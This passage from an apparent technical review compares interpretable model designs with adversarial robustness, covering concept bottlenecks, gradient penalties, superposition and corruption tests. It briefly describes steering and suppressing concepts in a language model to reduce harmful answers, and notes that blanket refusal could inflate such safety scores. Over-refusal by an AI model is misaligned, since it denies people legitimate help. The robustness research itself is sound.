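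In the 2025 design, the output layer received only the concept vectors, so every activation affected the scores regardless of what training rewarded. The remainder removes that guarantee. In the released model, h alone determines the text, and the activations determine only how the explanation divides the credit. The objection about causal effect is therefore right about the finished model as it normally runs. The random deletions during training weaken the objection somewhat, because they forced the model to manage without parts of the remainder.

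Supervised labels are harder to game than a score for neatness because they come from outside the model. An activation labelled "tenancy law" has to be high for text about tenancy law. But it can also carry other information, and one high activation in a chunk is enough to satisfy the label, which leaves the other tokens' activations freer to vary. The model can also infer the concept from its answer. A bird classifier can recognise a crow before its black wings, and a language model that has already selected "tenant" can infer from it that the passage concerns tenancy law. The statement "Tenancy law contributed 3.6 to 'tenant'" would then be arithmetically correct, but would wrongly suggest that the model identified the topic before the word.

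The objection applies most fully to penalties on an explanation score, such as the independence loss. Halving the length of the discovered vectors cuts this loss to a quarter without making them any less correlated with the labelled ones. The reconstruction loss discourages this shortcut, since shorter vectors would no longer add up to what is missing from h. There may be other shortcuts, because the independence loss detects only linear relationships and would not penalize information that L and D share nonlinearly.

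### Tests that would answer the objection

Deleting the remainder from the finished model directly tests how much the model relies on its concepts, because the text then has to come from them. Guide Labs did this on several benchmarks and reports only a small effect on accuracy. This is good evidence that the concepts together provide most of what the model needs for these tasks. The test doesn't show how much the labelled concepts contribute compared with the discovered ones, of which there are three times as many.

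Another test, called steering, is to add a concept's vector to the hidden states and see whether the text changes accordingly. After the main training run, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the team steered toward them. The team then added short training phases to teach the model to respond to steering. A language model scored the results from 0 to 2.

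| Method | Concept present | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering after the main run | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering in the final model | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering brings out a concept more strongly than prompting does, but it produces worse text. The scores show that people can use the vectors to control the model. They are weaker evidence about what the model does without steering, especially since it was trained to respond to steering.

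Suppression tests the objection more directly. If a label is accurate and the model relies on that concept to produce the related content, removing the concept should remove the content. If the content returns by another route, such as the discovered concepts or the remainder, the explanation was incomplete. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured steering on 2,000 samples but illustrated suppression with a single prompt, about a landlord who refuses to return a deposit.

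The method in the technical report also lowers the score of every token that the suppressed concept makes more likely. Words like "tenant" would then disappear even if the model were still writing about tenancy, so a fair test would have to omit this step and look for paraphrases of such words.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports the largest trial so far. The trial combined suppression with a second technique, which copies the concept activations of the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto the model's response. On prompts that ask for harmful content, such as instructions for weapons, the combination reduced the share of harmful answers from 80% to 29%. Because the trial used both techniques, it can't show how much suppression achieved alone, or why 29% of answers were still harmful. A model that refused everything would also score well, so judging the result requires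 the refusal rate on harmless prompts. Guide Labs says it has only begun to stress-test the approach.

A more decisive experiment would set one labelled concept to zero at every token, hold the remainder fixed, and have people check whether the topic still appears in the text. The control would be to remove an unrelated concept with an equally large contribution. Anyone can try this, because Guide Labs has released the model's weights and the code to run it.

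Researchers could test whether the labels matter by training a second model on shuffled labels, as others have done with image classifiers. If concepts with meaningless labels still supplied about 88% of the scores, that figure would not show whether the explanations are true. But the company has not released its training code, and the main run took 320 graphics processors about three weeks, so outsiders would probably have to start with a much smaller model.

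## Why a readable network might be harder to fool

The linear classifier described earlier had a perfect explanation, yet an invisible change to the picture could reverse its decision. Readability alone therefore doesn't protect a network, so any resistance to attack must come from another property that accompanies it. Researchers have proposed small and smooth gradients, features that overlap less, and a layer of concepts too narrow to pass on the details an attacker manipulates.

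### How far a small change can raise the loss

The gradients that attackers follow can also serve as an explanation. The gradient of the loss with respect to a pixel value is how fast the loss rises as that value increases, so a map of the largest gradients shows which pixels the prediction is most sensitive to. In ordinary networks, this map usually looks like noise.

Let g₁, g₂ and so on be these gradients, and let δ₁, δ₂ and so on be small changes to the pixel values. Then

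loss after the change ≈ loss before + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

If no change may be larger than ε, the attacker does best by adding ε wherever the gradient is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. Every term in the sum is then positive, which gives

largest rise in loss ≈ ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With so many values, even if the gradients have an average absolute size of only 0.001, their absolute sizes add up to about 150. With ε at 4/255, or 1.6% of the brightness range, the loss can rise by about 2.4. That rise would cut the probability a network gives the right class from 90% to about 8%.

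In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) measured the sum of absolute gradients in published ImageNet models. It averaged 3,892 in an ordinary vision transformer and 37 in an adversarially trained one of the same design. So robust networks do have small gradients, but the argument for explanation by design also requires that training can make gradients small directly, that doing so makes the network robust, and that the gradients become readable in the process.

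### Penalising the gradient

Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes a penalty that corrects a model's reasons as well as its answers. An expert marks the inputs that should not matter, and training minimises

prediction loss + λ × sum of squared gradients at the marked inputs

along with a standard penalty on large weights. One of Ross's examples is a model that learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk from pneumonia. The records showed this pattern because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. An expert who marked the asthma column would push the model towards other evidence. If nobody knows what to mark, Ross trains one model, marks the inputs with the largest gradients, and trains another that has to avoid them. Repeating this produces several accurate models with different reasons, from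 which an expert can choose.

Marking every input makes the penalty favour small gradients everywhere. Ross hypothesised that smooth gradients with fewer extreme values would make a network both easier to interpret and harder to attack. Ross and Doshi-Velez tested this on several datasets and architectures in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Their penalised networks resisted adversarial examples made to fool other networks. Examples made to fool the penalised networks also fooled the others, and people judged the resulting mistakes to be more reasonable. Ross described the robustness as equal to or better than that from adversarial training. However, *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) described the experimental evidence for such penalties as mixed and said they were not yet competitive with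 adversarial training that uses multi-step attacks.

### What a small gradient can hide

The derivation above treats the loss as a straight line, which is accurate only very close to the original picture. Suppose t is the share of the permitted change an attacker has used, and the loss in the attacker's direction is 0.1 + 0.2t + 3t². The slope at the original picture is 0.2, so the derivation gives a rise of 0.2 for the full attack, when the true rise is 3.2. A penalty calculated only at the original pictures can shrink the 0.2 without changing the 3.

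Training can also lower the penalty by making the network overconfident. If the network gives the right class a probability of almost 1, the loss is nearly flat around the picture, even if a small change to the picture would still change the decision. This is a form of gradient masking. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested an ordinary network that seems to show it on a small scale. A ten-step gradient attack failed on 0.25% of the images, and on those the gradients added up to 0.03 on average, compared with about 3,000 on the rest. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes one without gradients, then reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

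One way to check for masking is to make adversarial examples on another network and try them on the one being tested. If they work better than examples made on the tested network itself, its gradients are probably a poor guide for the attack. Ross and Doshi-Velez's results on transferred examples are therefore some evidence against masking. They are weaker evidence of security, because an attacker with full access to a model can usually do better than one who has to use examples made on another.

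### The penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that earlier gradient penalties had disappointed partly because of the networks they were used on. Many networks use ReLU, a function whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, so their gradients change abruptly and training cannot reliably reduce a penalty on those gradients. A ReLU network trained with the penalty classified only 17% of unaltered pictures and 7% of attacked ones correctly. With a smooth function called GeLU instead, the figures rose to 60% and 30%, close to the 59% and 33% that adversarial training achieved with the same function.

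The main experiment used a vision transformer, which already has smooth functions. The attack, AutoAttack, could change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| Gradients aligned with edges | 76.8% | 35.0% |

The gradient penalty achieved about nine tenths of the robustness of adversarial training. It used about 60% of the computation and no altered pictures in training. Against changes of up to 1/255, the two methods differed by only 0.4 points.

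The result also passed the usual checks for masking. The penalised network kept 64% accuracy on examples transferred from the adversarially trained network and 54% when the same attack was made on it directly, which is the order expected of a real defence. Curvature seems to account for some of the remaining gap. The two networks have gradients and curvature of about the same size at the original pictures, but both measures grow faster in the penalised network as the attacker moves away from the picture.

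*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) presents a more recent method that does not use input gradients during training. It penalises a network's sensitivity along a small set of directions, which the training program recomputes at each step. For inputs of 784 values, seven directions accounted for about two thirds of the adversarial effect. This defence also passed the transfer check, but multi-step adversarial training was still substantially better against large changes.

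Small gradients therefore give a network considerable robustness, provided it is smooth. The penalty also makes the gradients more readable. In the ordinary transformer, gradients tend to be largest in flat areas of the picture, with a correlation of −0.45 between gradient size and edge strength. In the penalised and adversarially trained networks, the correlation is +0.56, and the gradient maps resemble the pictures. But this doesn't show that the readability contributes to the robustness, because it could be a side effect of making the gradients small.

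### Robust networks have readable gradients

Adversarial training produces readable gradients, even though that isn't its goal. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2023) describes how earlier researchers noticed this. Changing a picture to raise an adversarially trained network's score for "dog" makes dog-like features appear, while the same procedure with an ordinary network adds only noise. Gradients that produce recognizable features in this way are called perceptually aligned.

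*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) summarises a theory of why a readable network might be harder to fool. Realistic pictures make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels. If training makes a classifier less sensitive to changes that make a picture unrealistic than to changes that turn one realistic picture into another, its gradients have to point mostly along the realistic changes, which people can recognise. Such gradients can also help an attacker. According to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), more robust models tend to leak more to attackers who try to reconstruct training data.

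The finding that robust networks are readable doesn't show that readable networks are robust. Robust networks might be a small minority of readable ones, and the linear classifier, for example, is readable but easy to fool. Testing whether readable networks are robust requires training a network for readable gradients but not for robustness, and then attacking it.

### Training for readable gradients alone

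Ganz and colleagues did this with a loss that rewards the direction of the gradient and ignores its size:

prediction loss + λ × sum over classes of (1 − cosine of the angle between the gradient and a target direction)

The gradient here is the gradient of a class's score. For each picture and class, the target is a direction in which the picture should change to look more like that class. In the simplest version, the target always points towards a single training picture chosen for each class. The most elaborate version uses a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise. Its target is the difference between the direction that makes a picture more realistic and the direction that makes it a more realistic member of the class.

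They tested the networks with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. One version of the attack limited the overall change, measured as the length of the vector δ, to 0.5, and the other limited the change to each value to 8/255. "Aligned" in the table means the diffusion version.

| Network | Training | Clean | Overall limit | Limit per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
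| ResNet-18 | Aligned | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, overall limit | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial, limit per value | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |
| Vision transformer | Aligned | 85.8% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
| Vision transformer | Adversarial, overall limit | 72.8% | 43.0% | 8.1% |
| Vision transformer | Adversarial, limit per value | 62.2% | 42.8% | 24.6% |

Raising λ made the gradients more recognisable and the networks more robust. Adding the loss to two kinds of adversarial training also improved robustness, by 0.9 to 5.3 points. On STL, which has only 5,000 training pictures, the aligned network outperformed the adversarially trained ones by a wide margin. Some of these comparisons are against weak baselines, since adversarial training works badly on small datasets and on transformers trained from scratch.

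This is the best evidence that training for a kind of readability can produce robustness, but it doesn't clearly show that readability is the cause. The target directions also contain information about what the other classes look like, which ordinary labels don't. Even the version that always points towards one arbitrary picture per class raised robust accuracy from 0% to 46.6% under the overall limit. A direction towards one particular dog is a poor explanation of how any other picture could look more like a dog, so much of the gain doesn't seem to depend on the quality of the explanation.

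Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues noted that the method had brought only small benefits on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, and tried a simpler target on the full ImageNet. They trained the network so that the gradient of the score for a likely class matched the edges in the picture, again without limiting the gradient's size. This gave 35% robust accuracy (the last row of their table), about 60% of the robust accuracy that adversarial training achieved. They concluded that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness.

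One of their failed attempts suggests a narrower conclusion. It used a saliency map, which shows only the absolute size of the gradient at each pixel. Training matched the map to the edges, but the network did not become robust. Its gradients had come to alternate rapidly in sign. If neighbouring pixels along an edge have gradients of +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, the map shows a clean, even line, but an attacker can still use all three by brightening the first and third pixels and darkening the second. A person would have found the map readable, but it left out the signs of the gradients, which the attacker needed.

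Developers can also alter the gradients of a standard classifier arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy, according to a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret cited in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026). One way is to add the same function of the picture to every class's score. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so they stay the same, while every score's gradient changes. Someone could use this to give a fragile network attractive explanations, so an auditor who wants to infer robustness from gradients would still have to test the network with attacks.

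*DeepDefense* (2025) proposes another kind of alignment, in which the gradient of the loss points in the same direction as the input. To a first approximation, changes at right angles to the input then have no effect on the loss. This argument does not cover changes along the input, and the warning about curvature still applies to changes at right angles to it.

### How small pushes on overlapping features add up

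Superposition, the overlap between a network's features, gives an attacker many ways to influence the same feature. Each feature has a direction in the network's internal space, and when two directions overlap, activating one feature slightly activates the other. Suppose the feature for "hooked beak" has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 1,000 other features. Pushing each of them by 0.01 adds

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.5

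to the beak feature. Where an overlap is negative, the attacker pushes that feature down instead of up. On ordinary pictures few features are active at once, so the network can suppress the small stray activations with a threshold. Random noise does little damage either, because pushes with random signs mostly cancel. In this example they would typically add up to about 0.016. An attack works because it coordinates them.

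If superposition also makes neurons hard to read, training that reduces it should make a network both more readable and more robust. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition might even be the main cause of adversarial examples. They add that making a network more robust would then unavoidably reduce its capability, since superposition lets a network do the work of a larger one.

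Gorton and Lewis began with toy models that squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features are rarer in the data, such a model stores more of them in superposition. Models with more superposition were easier to attack, except that vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension and, in the models they compared in detail, cut the average overlap between features by about half. But robust models were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the amount of overlap isn't the only factor.

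*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies a toy classifier that adds up evidence for each class and picks the class with the most. With two internal dimensions, its accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. When there were as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. The overlaps between features also predicted the direction of the attacks, with a cosine of at least 0.92 between the best direction in theory and the one an attack found. Models with similar arrangements of features shared weaknesses, which may help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

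### What happens in real image networks

No one knows how to remove superposition from a real network without changing anything else, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robust training reduces it. They trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of ResNet18, an image network. For the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust versions more accurately. This suggests that those versions have less superposition, since overlapping features are harder to separate, but reconstruction accuracy is an indirect measure.

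Stevinson and colleagues came closer to testing whether less overlap makes a network harder to fool. They gave vision transformers a narrow layer just before the output and varied its width. On CIFAR-10, widening the layer from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between the directions for the ten classes from 0.61 to 0.12. Accuracy rose from 58% to 89% on clean images, but only from 11.5% to 13.8% under attack, so the network with less overlap lost a slightly larger share of its accuracy when attacked.

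The overlaps did shape the attacks. In the narrow network, an attack that made the network mistake a truck for a car also changed the scores for other classes, in a pattern that the overlaps predicted well. This pattern largely disappeared in the wide network, but the attacks still succeeded. The experiment changed the overlap only in the last layer, so superposition in earlier layers might explain the remaining vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary.

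*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) proposes a reason why adversarially trained networks have less superposition. In tests on toy data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested, while ordinary models kept all 70 at two of them. Elimadi suggests that adversarial training discards features that small changes easily disturb, and superposition falls because there is less to store. This makes it less certain that reducing superposition would make a network more robust, since doing so while keeping the fragile features might help much less.

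The experiment's design partly accounts for its result. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the permitted attack was several times larger than any value a weak feature could take. A model under such an attack gains little from storing the weak features. Elimadi acknowledges that the explanation still needs testing in real networks.

| Claim | Toy models | Real image networks |
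|---|---|---|
| Robust training reduces superposition | Shown by Gorton and Lewis, and by Elimadi | Indirect evidence in ResNet18 |
| Reducing superposition gives robustness | Shown by Gorton and Lewis, and by Stevinson and colleagues | Not shown; reducing overlap in the last layer made almost no difference |

The claim that would support explanation by design is the one in the second row.

### Weight-sparse transformers

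Weight-sparse transformers are the most obvious place to look for the benefit, because their training is meant to discourage superposition. Nobody seems to have measured whether they resist attack better than dense models. Gao and colleagues did not make this comparison, and dense models share the weakness they found by reading the bracket circuit. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call a weight robustly interpretable, they mean that its description holds up on new text, not that the model resists attack.

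There are reasons to doubt both premises. Gao and colleagues report that their models still spread some concepts over several nodes that also have other functions, and that a little superposition may be fundamentally useful. Having few connections also doesn't limit an attacker by itself. As in the derivation for pixels, how far small input changes can move a neuron depends on the sum of its absolute weights. A neuron with 2,000 inputs and weights of 0.01 has the same sum as one with five inputs and weights of 4, so changing every input by the same small amount can move both equally far.

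Studies of other sparse networks disagree about whether sparsity improves robustness. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites some that found it does and others that found any benefit depends on the kind and degree of sparsity and on the attack. It also cites evidence that very high sparsity with no regular pattern, which these transformers have, can make a network vulnerable by causing a layer to stretch its input much more in some directions than in others.

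More encouragingly, *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) reports that features with a single meaning made models more robust to noisy inputs, wrong training labels and unfamiliar kinds of data. These threats differ from deliberate attack, and resistance to noise is weak evidence of resistance to attack, because random changes to an input mostly cancel out and coordinated ones don't.

OpenAI has released its sparse transformers, so testing them directly would be fairly easy. A fair test would pair each with a dense model that predicts text equally well and let an attacker change the same number of input tokens for both. Text has no equivalent of a faint change to every pixel, so results from images may not apply to text.

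### Filtering out what the attacker changes

A concept bottleneck might protect a classifier more directly. Attacks on images usually rely on faint patterns that people don't notice. The argument is that these patterns can't affect an answer that depends only on visible properties, such as wing bars and beaks.

The argument works only if the faint patterns don't change the concept values. In the earlier example, a photograph had values of 0.9 for wing bars and 0.2 for a hooked beak, and species A beat species B by 1.60 to 1.05. Lowering wing bars by 0.1 and raising the beak by 0.1 makes both scores 1.30. The answer is therefore safe only if the attacker cannot shift the two values by that much. More generally, if no concept value can move by more than η, the lead of one class over another can shrink by at most

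η × sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' weights

which here is η × (1.5 + 4), or 5.5η. For the filter to work, every change within the attacker's limit has to leave the concept values close enough to the originals to keep this below the lead of 0.55.

That requires g, the network that estimates the concepts, to be robust in the same way an ordinary classifier would need to be. The bottleneck doesn't make it so. In most designs g is an ordinary image network, and an attacker with full access can use its gradients to raise the score for "hooked beak" just as they would raise the score for "species B". The faint pattern then changes the answer through the beak score. Hoffmann and colleagues did something very similar to prototype networks when they made one match a bird's head to its stomach.

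Leakage makes the filter weaker still. The leaky model described earlier distinguished species C from species D by comparing 0.95 with 0.90, using weights of 20 and −20. Its lead of 2 disappears if each value moves 0.025 toward the other. The reader would see "wing bars, hooked beak" both before and after the attack. Label-free bottlenecks with thousands of concepts filter out almost nothing even when g is well behaved. The same is true of Steerling-8B's concept layer, because of its remainder.

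Rounding the concepts to zero or one blocks small shifts, so a beak value of 0.2 has to rise above 0.5 before anything changes. Once it does, the concept's full weight takes effect at once, and in this example B overtakes A. Rounding can also cause gradient masking, but a competent attacker would get around that by targeting the unrounded values.

Named concepts might still help. As Koh and colleagues suggested, g learns a shared concept from more varied pictures than any one species provides. Large, visible properties may also be harder to imitate with faint changes than the fine texture an ordinary classifier can use. But this requires g to recognise beaks from the beaks themselves, and tests by Alshami and colleagues suggest that it often doesn't.

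The transformers of Stevinson and colleagues offer a partial test. Narrowing their last layer to two numbers filtered out a great deal of information, but accuracy under attack stayed between 11.5% and 13.8% at every width. This shows that a narrow layer isn't enough, though it doesn't rule out a benefit from training on concepts, because the numbers had no concept labels. Unless training on concept labels makes g itself more stable, a concept bottleneck should be about as easy to fool as an ordinary network with the same encoder.

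## How concept models perform on attacked and corrupted inputs

The first two studies of how concept models hold up under attack seemed to contradict each other because they measured different things. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, found that slight changes to a picture could alter its concept values. Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, found that concept models often gave more correct answers under attack than an ordinary network.

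### Attacking the explanation

Sinha and colleagues studied attacks meant to change the concept values without changing the answer. In the earlier example, species A beat species B with wing bars at 0.9 and a hooked beak at 0.2. If an attacker lowers these values to 0.4 and 0, the list changes to "no wing bars". Species A still wins, by 0.80 to 0.20, so someone who checks only the species would not notice the attack.

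They ran such attacks on handwritten digits and on the bird photographs and knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. The table shows how often an attack erased a concept that the model had detected. For the knees, where concepts are grades, an erasure meant moving the value by more than 2.

| Model and attack | Digits | Birds | Knees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential training | 44% | 56% | 54% |
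| Joint training, attack that ignores concepts | 4% | 1% | 0% |

Another attack inserted false concepts. On the bird images, it added about a third as many concepts as the joint model had originally found, while 92% of the original ones remained. In a hospital, a false report of bone spurs could lead to unnecessary drugs or surgery even if the overall arthritis grade is right.

The last row of the table shows that an attack that ignores the concepts hardly changes them, so a developer who runs only standard attacks would not discover how easily the explanation can be altered. However, the attacks on the bird images were allowed fairly large changes. An attack could take up to 1,000 steps of 0.0001 to erase a concept, for a total change of up to a tenth of the brightness range. That is about three times the limit of 8/255 that many other studies use.

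Sinha and colleagues' results show that the explanation is fragile. They did not test an ordinary network, which has no named concepts to erase, so the results can't show whether a bottleneck makes the answer more or less fragile.

### Attacking the answer

Rasheed and colleagues measured how often the final answer stayed correct. Their ordinary network had the same layers as their concept models, including a narrow layer of 112 numbers for the bird images, but was trained without concept labels. Any difference in robustness must therefore come from training on concepts, not from the narrow layer.

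The attack altered each image in repeated small steps along the gradient, within a limit on how far each pixel value could move. On the digits, once the limit passed 0.1, the sequential model was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network and 2.2 points more accurate than the joint model. On the birds, the ordinary network was more accurate on unaltered pictures and at limits between 0.0005 and 0.001. The sequential model then overtook it and led by 10.7 points at 0.005. But that limit is only about 1.3/255, roughly one step of brightness in an ordinary image file.

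Rasheed and colleagues also argue mathematically that a bottleneck must reduce the gradient because it filters out irrelevant variation. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole model is the product of the gradients of its two parts. But the rule does not make this product smaller than the gradient of an ordinary network, which in their experiment has the same two parts. Only their measurements can therefore support the claim, and they attacked the undefended models with just one gradient method, so gradient masking could explain the results.

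After adversarial training, the ranking on the bird images reversed. The ordinary network was about 9% more accurate under attack than the concept models. It also did better against attack strengths it had not trained on and against two other attacks. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network adapts more easily because it doesn't have to keep to a fixed set of concepts.

The two studies are compatible, because a model can still get the species right when its list of concepts changes. In both, jointly trained models tend to be more fragile. Leakage may be part of the reason, since some of the extra information that joint training lets in may be easy to disturb. One clear exception was Sinha and colleagues' attempt to shift all the knee concepts at once, which moved the values about twice as far in the sequential model as in the joint one.

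### Emotions in film music

The most favourable result for concept models comes from outside image recognition. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) tested models that rate excerpts of film music for eight qualities, such as anger, tenderness and tension. The concept model first estimates seven musical properties, including melodiousness, dissonance and rhythmic stability, then computes the ratings from them with a single linear layer.

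They compared the concept model with two black boxes. One predicts the emotion ratings directly, and the other has the same seven-number layer as the concept model but learns only from those ratings. They also adversarially trained a version of each black box. The table shows how well the predictions correlated with people's ratings on unaltered music, averaged over ten training runs.

| Model | Correlation |
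|---|---|
| Direct black box | 0.73 |
| Black box with seven-number layer | 0.70 |
| Concept model | 0.67 |
| Direct black box, adversarially trained | 0.67 |
| Seven-number black box, adversarially trained | 0.66 |

Under attack, errors grew much more in the two ordinary black-box models than in the concept model, which was about as robust as the adversarially trained models. The concept model was trained without any altered music, so training it took less computation than adversarial training. On unaltered music, its correlation dropped about as much as that of the adversarially trained models.

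The black box with the seven-number layer rules out the architecture as the cause, but the cause could still be the extra training data. All the models learned emotions from the same collection of 360 excerpts, using 80% of them for training. Only the concept model also learned from a collection of 5,000 snippets that musicians had rated for the seven properties. This collection includes the 360 excerpts, so it adds 4,640 snippets that the black boxes were not trained on. Training on over ten times as much music may make a network more stable, whatever the labels mean. One could test this by training another model on the same 5,000 snippets with the musicians' ratings shuffled among them.

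The strength of the attack is also in doubt. It could change each input value by at most 0.001, but each step had a size of 0.002, so the first step overshoots and the program cuts it back to +0.001 or −0.001. Each later step either leaves the change at that limit or moves it to the opposite one. Except where the gradient is exactly zero, the attack can therefore try only these two extremes, never a smaller change such as 0.0005. As described, it also returns the result of its last step, out of up to 1,000, even if an earlier step caused a larger error.

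Hoedt and colleagues chose these settings by a search on validation data, and the attack was strong enough to ruin the black-box models' predictions. But a model can resist an attack with steps this large and still be vulnerable to one with smaller steps. They report no gradient-free attacks and no tests with adversarial examples made on another model. The test set had only about 36 excerpts.

### Moving the latent code and flipping concepts

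In September 2026, Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to explain the conflicting results by separating two kinds of change. They used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers called a latent code into a picture. They added a layer of named concepts inside it so they could switch a concept on or off and redraw the picture. A geometric change shifts the latent code slightly, while a semantic change flips some of the concepts. The classifiers receive only the resulting pictures.

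The ordinary classifier was a ResNet-50, and the concept model was a post-hoc bottleneck built on the same type of network. The comparison used only pictures that both models classified the same way, and measured how often each model then changed its answer.

| Change to generated birds | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Latent shift of 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Latent shift of 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
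| One concept flipped | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| Five concepts flipped | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Ten concepts flipped | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The bottleneck changed its answer more often at all nine strengths tested, but only the difference at five flipped concepts was statistically significant after correction for the nine comparisons. On RIVAL-10, a set of ten everyday classes with 18 concepts, latent shifts almost never changed either model's answer.

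Adding classes to RIVAL-10 that resembled the original ones made the task harder and the differences between models clearer. With ten such classes and a latent shift of 0.3, the ordinary ResNet-50 changed 8.0% of its answers and the bottleneck changed 6.1%. With DenseNet-161 the order reversed: the ordinary network changed 6.7% and the bottleneck 10.0%. The number of concepts also had no consistent effect. When ten concepts were flipped, the bottleneck with 27 concepts was very slightly more stable than the ordinary network, and the one with 36 was slightly less stable.

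The measurements count every flip as instability, but some flips may be correct. If the generator redraws a bird with a different beak, wing colour and breast, the bird may now look like another species, and a classifier may be right to change its answer. A concept model should, if anything, be more sensitive to such changes, since it bases its decisions on those properties.

### Guarantees and gradient attacks

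Random changes can miss the worst case, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues also calculated certified radii. A certified radius is a distance within which no change at all can alter the answer. They obtained it by randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the latent code 1,000 times and takes the most common answer. If the noise has size σ, and the two most common answers have shares p₁ and p₂, the radius is

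R = (σ / 2) × (z(p₁) − z(p₂))

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve. With σ at 0.1 and shares of 90% and 10%, the two positions are 1.28 and −1.28, which gives a radius of about 0.128. In practice the shares are estimates, so the calculation uses cautious bounds on them, and the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

The next table adds PixPNet, one of the prototype networks mentioned earlier. The radius is an average over the pictures that the smoothed model still classified correctly.

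| Model | Correct, σ = 0.10 | Radius | Correct, σ = 0.30 | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.7% | 0.103 | 62.4% | 0.126 |
| Concept bottleneck | 77.2% | 0.092 | 57.1% | 0.118 |
| PixPNet | 82.9% | 0.068 | 56.2% | 0.084 |

Neither readable model gained a larger guarantee on the bird pictures. PixPNet also changed its answers more often than the ordinary network in all four tests with random changes. With latent noise of 0.10, for example, it changed 44.0% of its answers, compared with 39.2% for the ordinary network. Guarantees against flipped concepts were almost useless on the bird pictures for every model. In the comparison with PixPNet, at most 1.75% of the pictures had a guarantee against even one flip.

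The results were different for the gradient attacks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues let an attacker follow gradients through the generator and the classifier together, and measured how many generated bird images each model still classified correctly.

| Attack on | Limit | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
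| Generator's concepts | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

The bottleneck made the classifier more robust to attacks on the latent code but less robust to attacks on the concepts. Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck reduces the effect of some changes but gives the attacker another part of the model to target. Their attack doesn't quite show the second part, because it changes the generator's concepts and never alters the classifier's bottleneck directly. A simpler explanation for the lower robustness is that the concept model relies more on the properties that the attack alters.

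The advantage against latent attacks is the best evidence in this study that concepts protect a network, but it is hard to reconcile with the results for random changes and certified radii, which slightly favoured the ordinary network. The attack used a single loss function, so the advantage may only mean that the attack worked less well on the bottleneck. The researchers call it a stress test, not a head-to-head comparison.

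All their experiments used generated pictures, but a real attacker changes the pixels of a photograph and can produce pictures that the generator never would. They also all used post-hoc bottlenecks on a frozen network, so they don't show whether training a whole network on concept labels makes it more stable.

### Noise, fog and dead pixels

Cameras can fail without an attack, and a concept model's explanation should still be meaningful when they do. In November 2026, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues tested the three CLIP-based bottlenecks described earlier on ten kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and dead pixels, each at five levels of severity. They ran each picture through the same frozen model twice, once clean and once corrupted.

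At the harshest level, the concept with the highest value changed in 82–91% of ImageNet pictures and 89–100% of bird pictures, averaged over the ten corruptions. The changes went beyond swaps between near-synonyms, which could occur with thousands of concepts. On ImageNet, typically fewer than two of the top five concepts stayed in the top five, and accuracy fell from 70–75% to 27–35%. The models still produced a list of concepts for each picture, without any warning that the list had changed.

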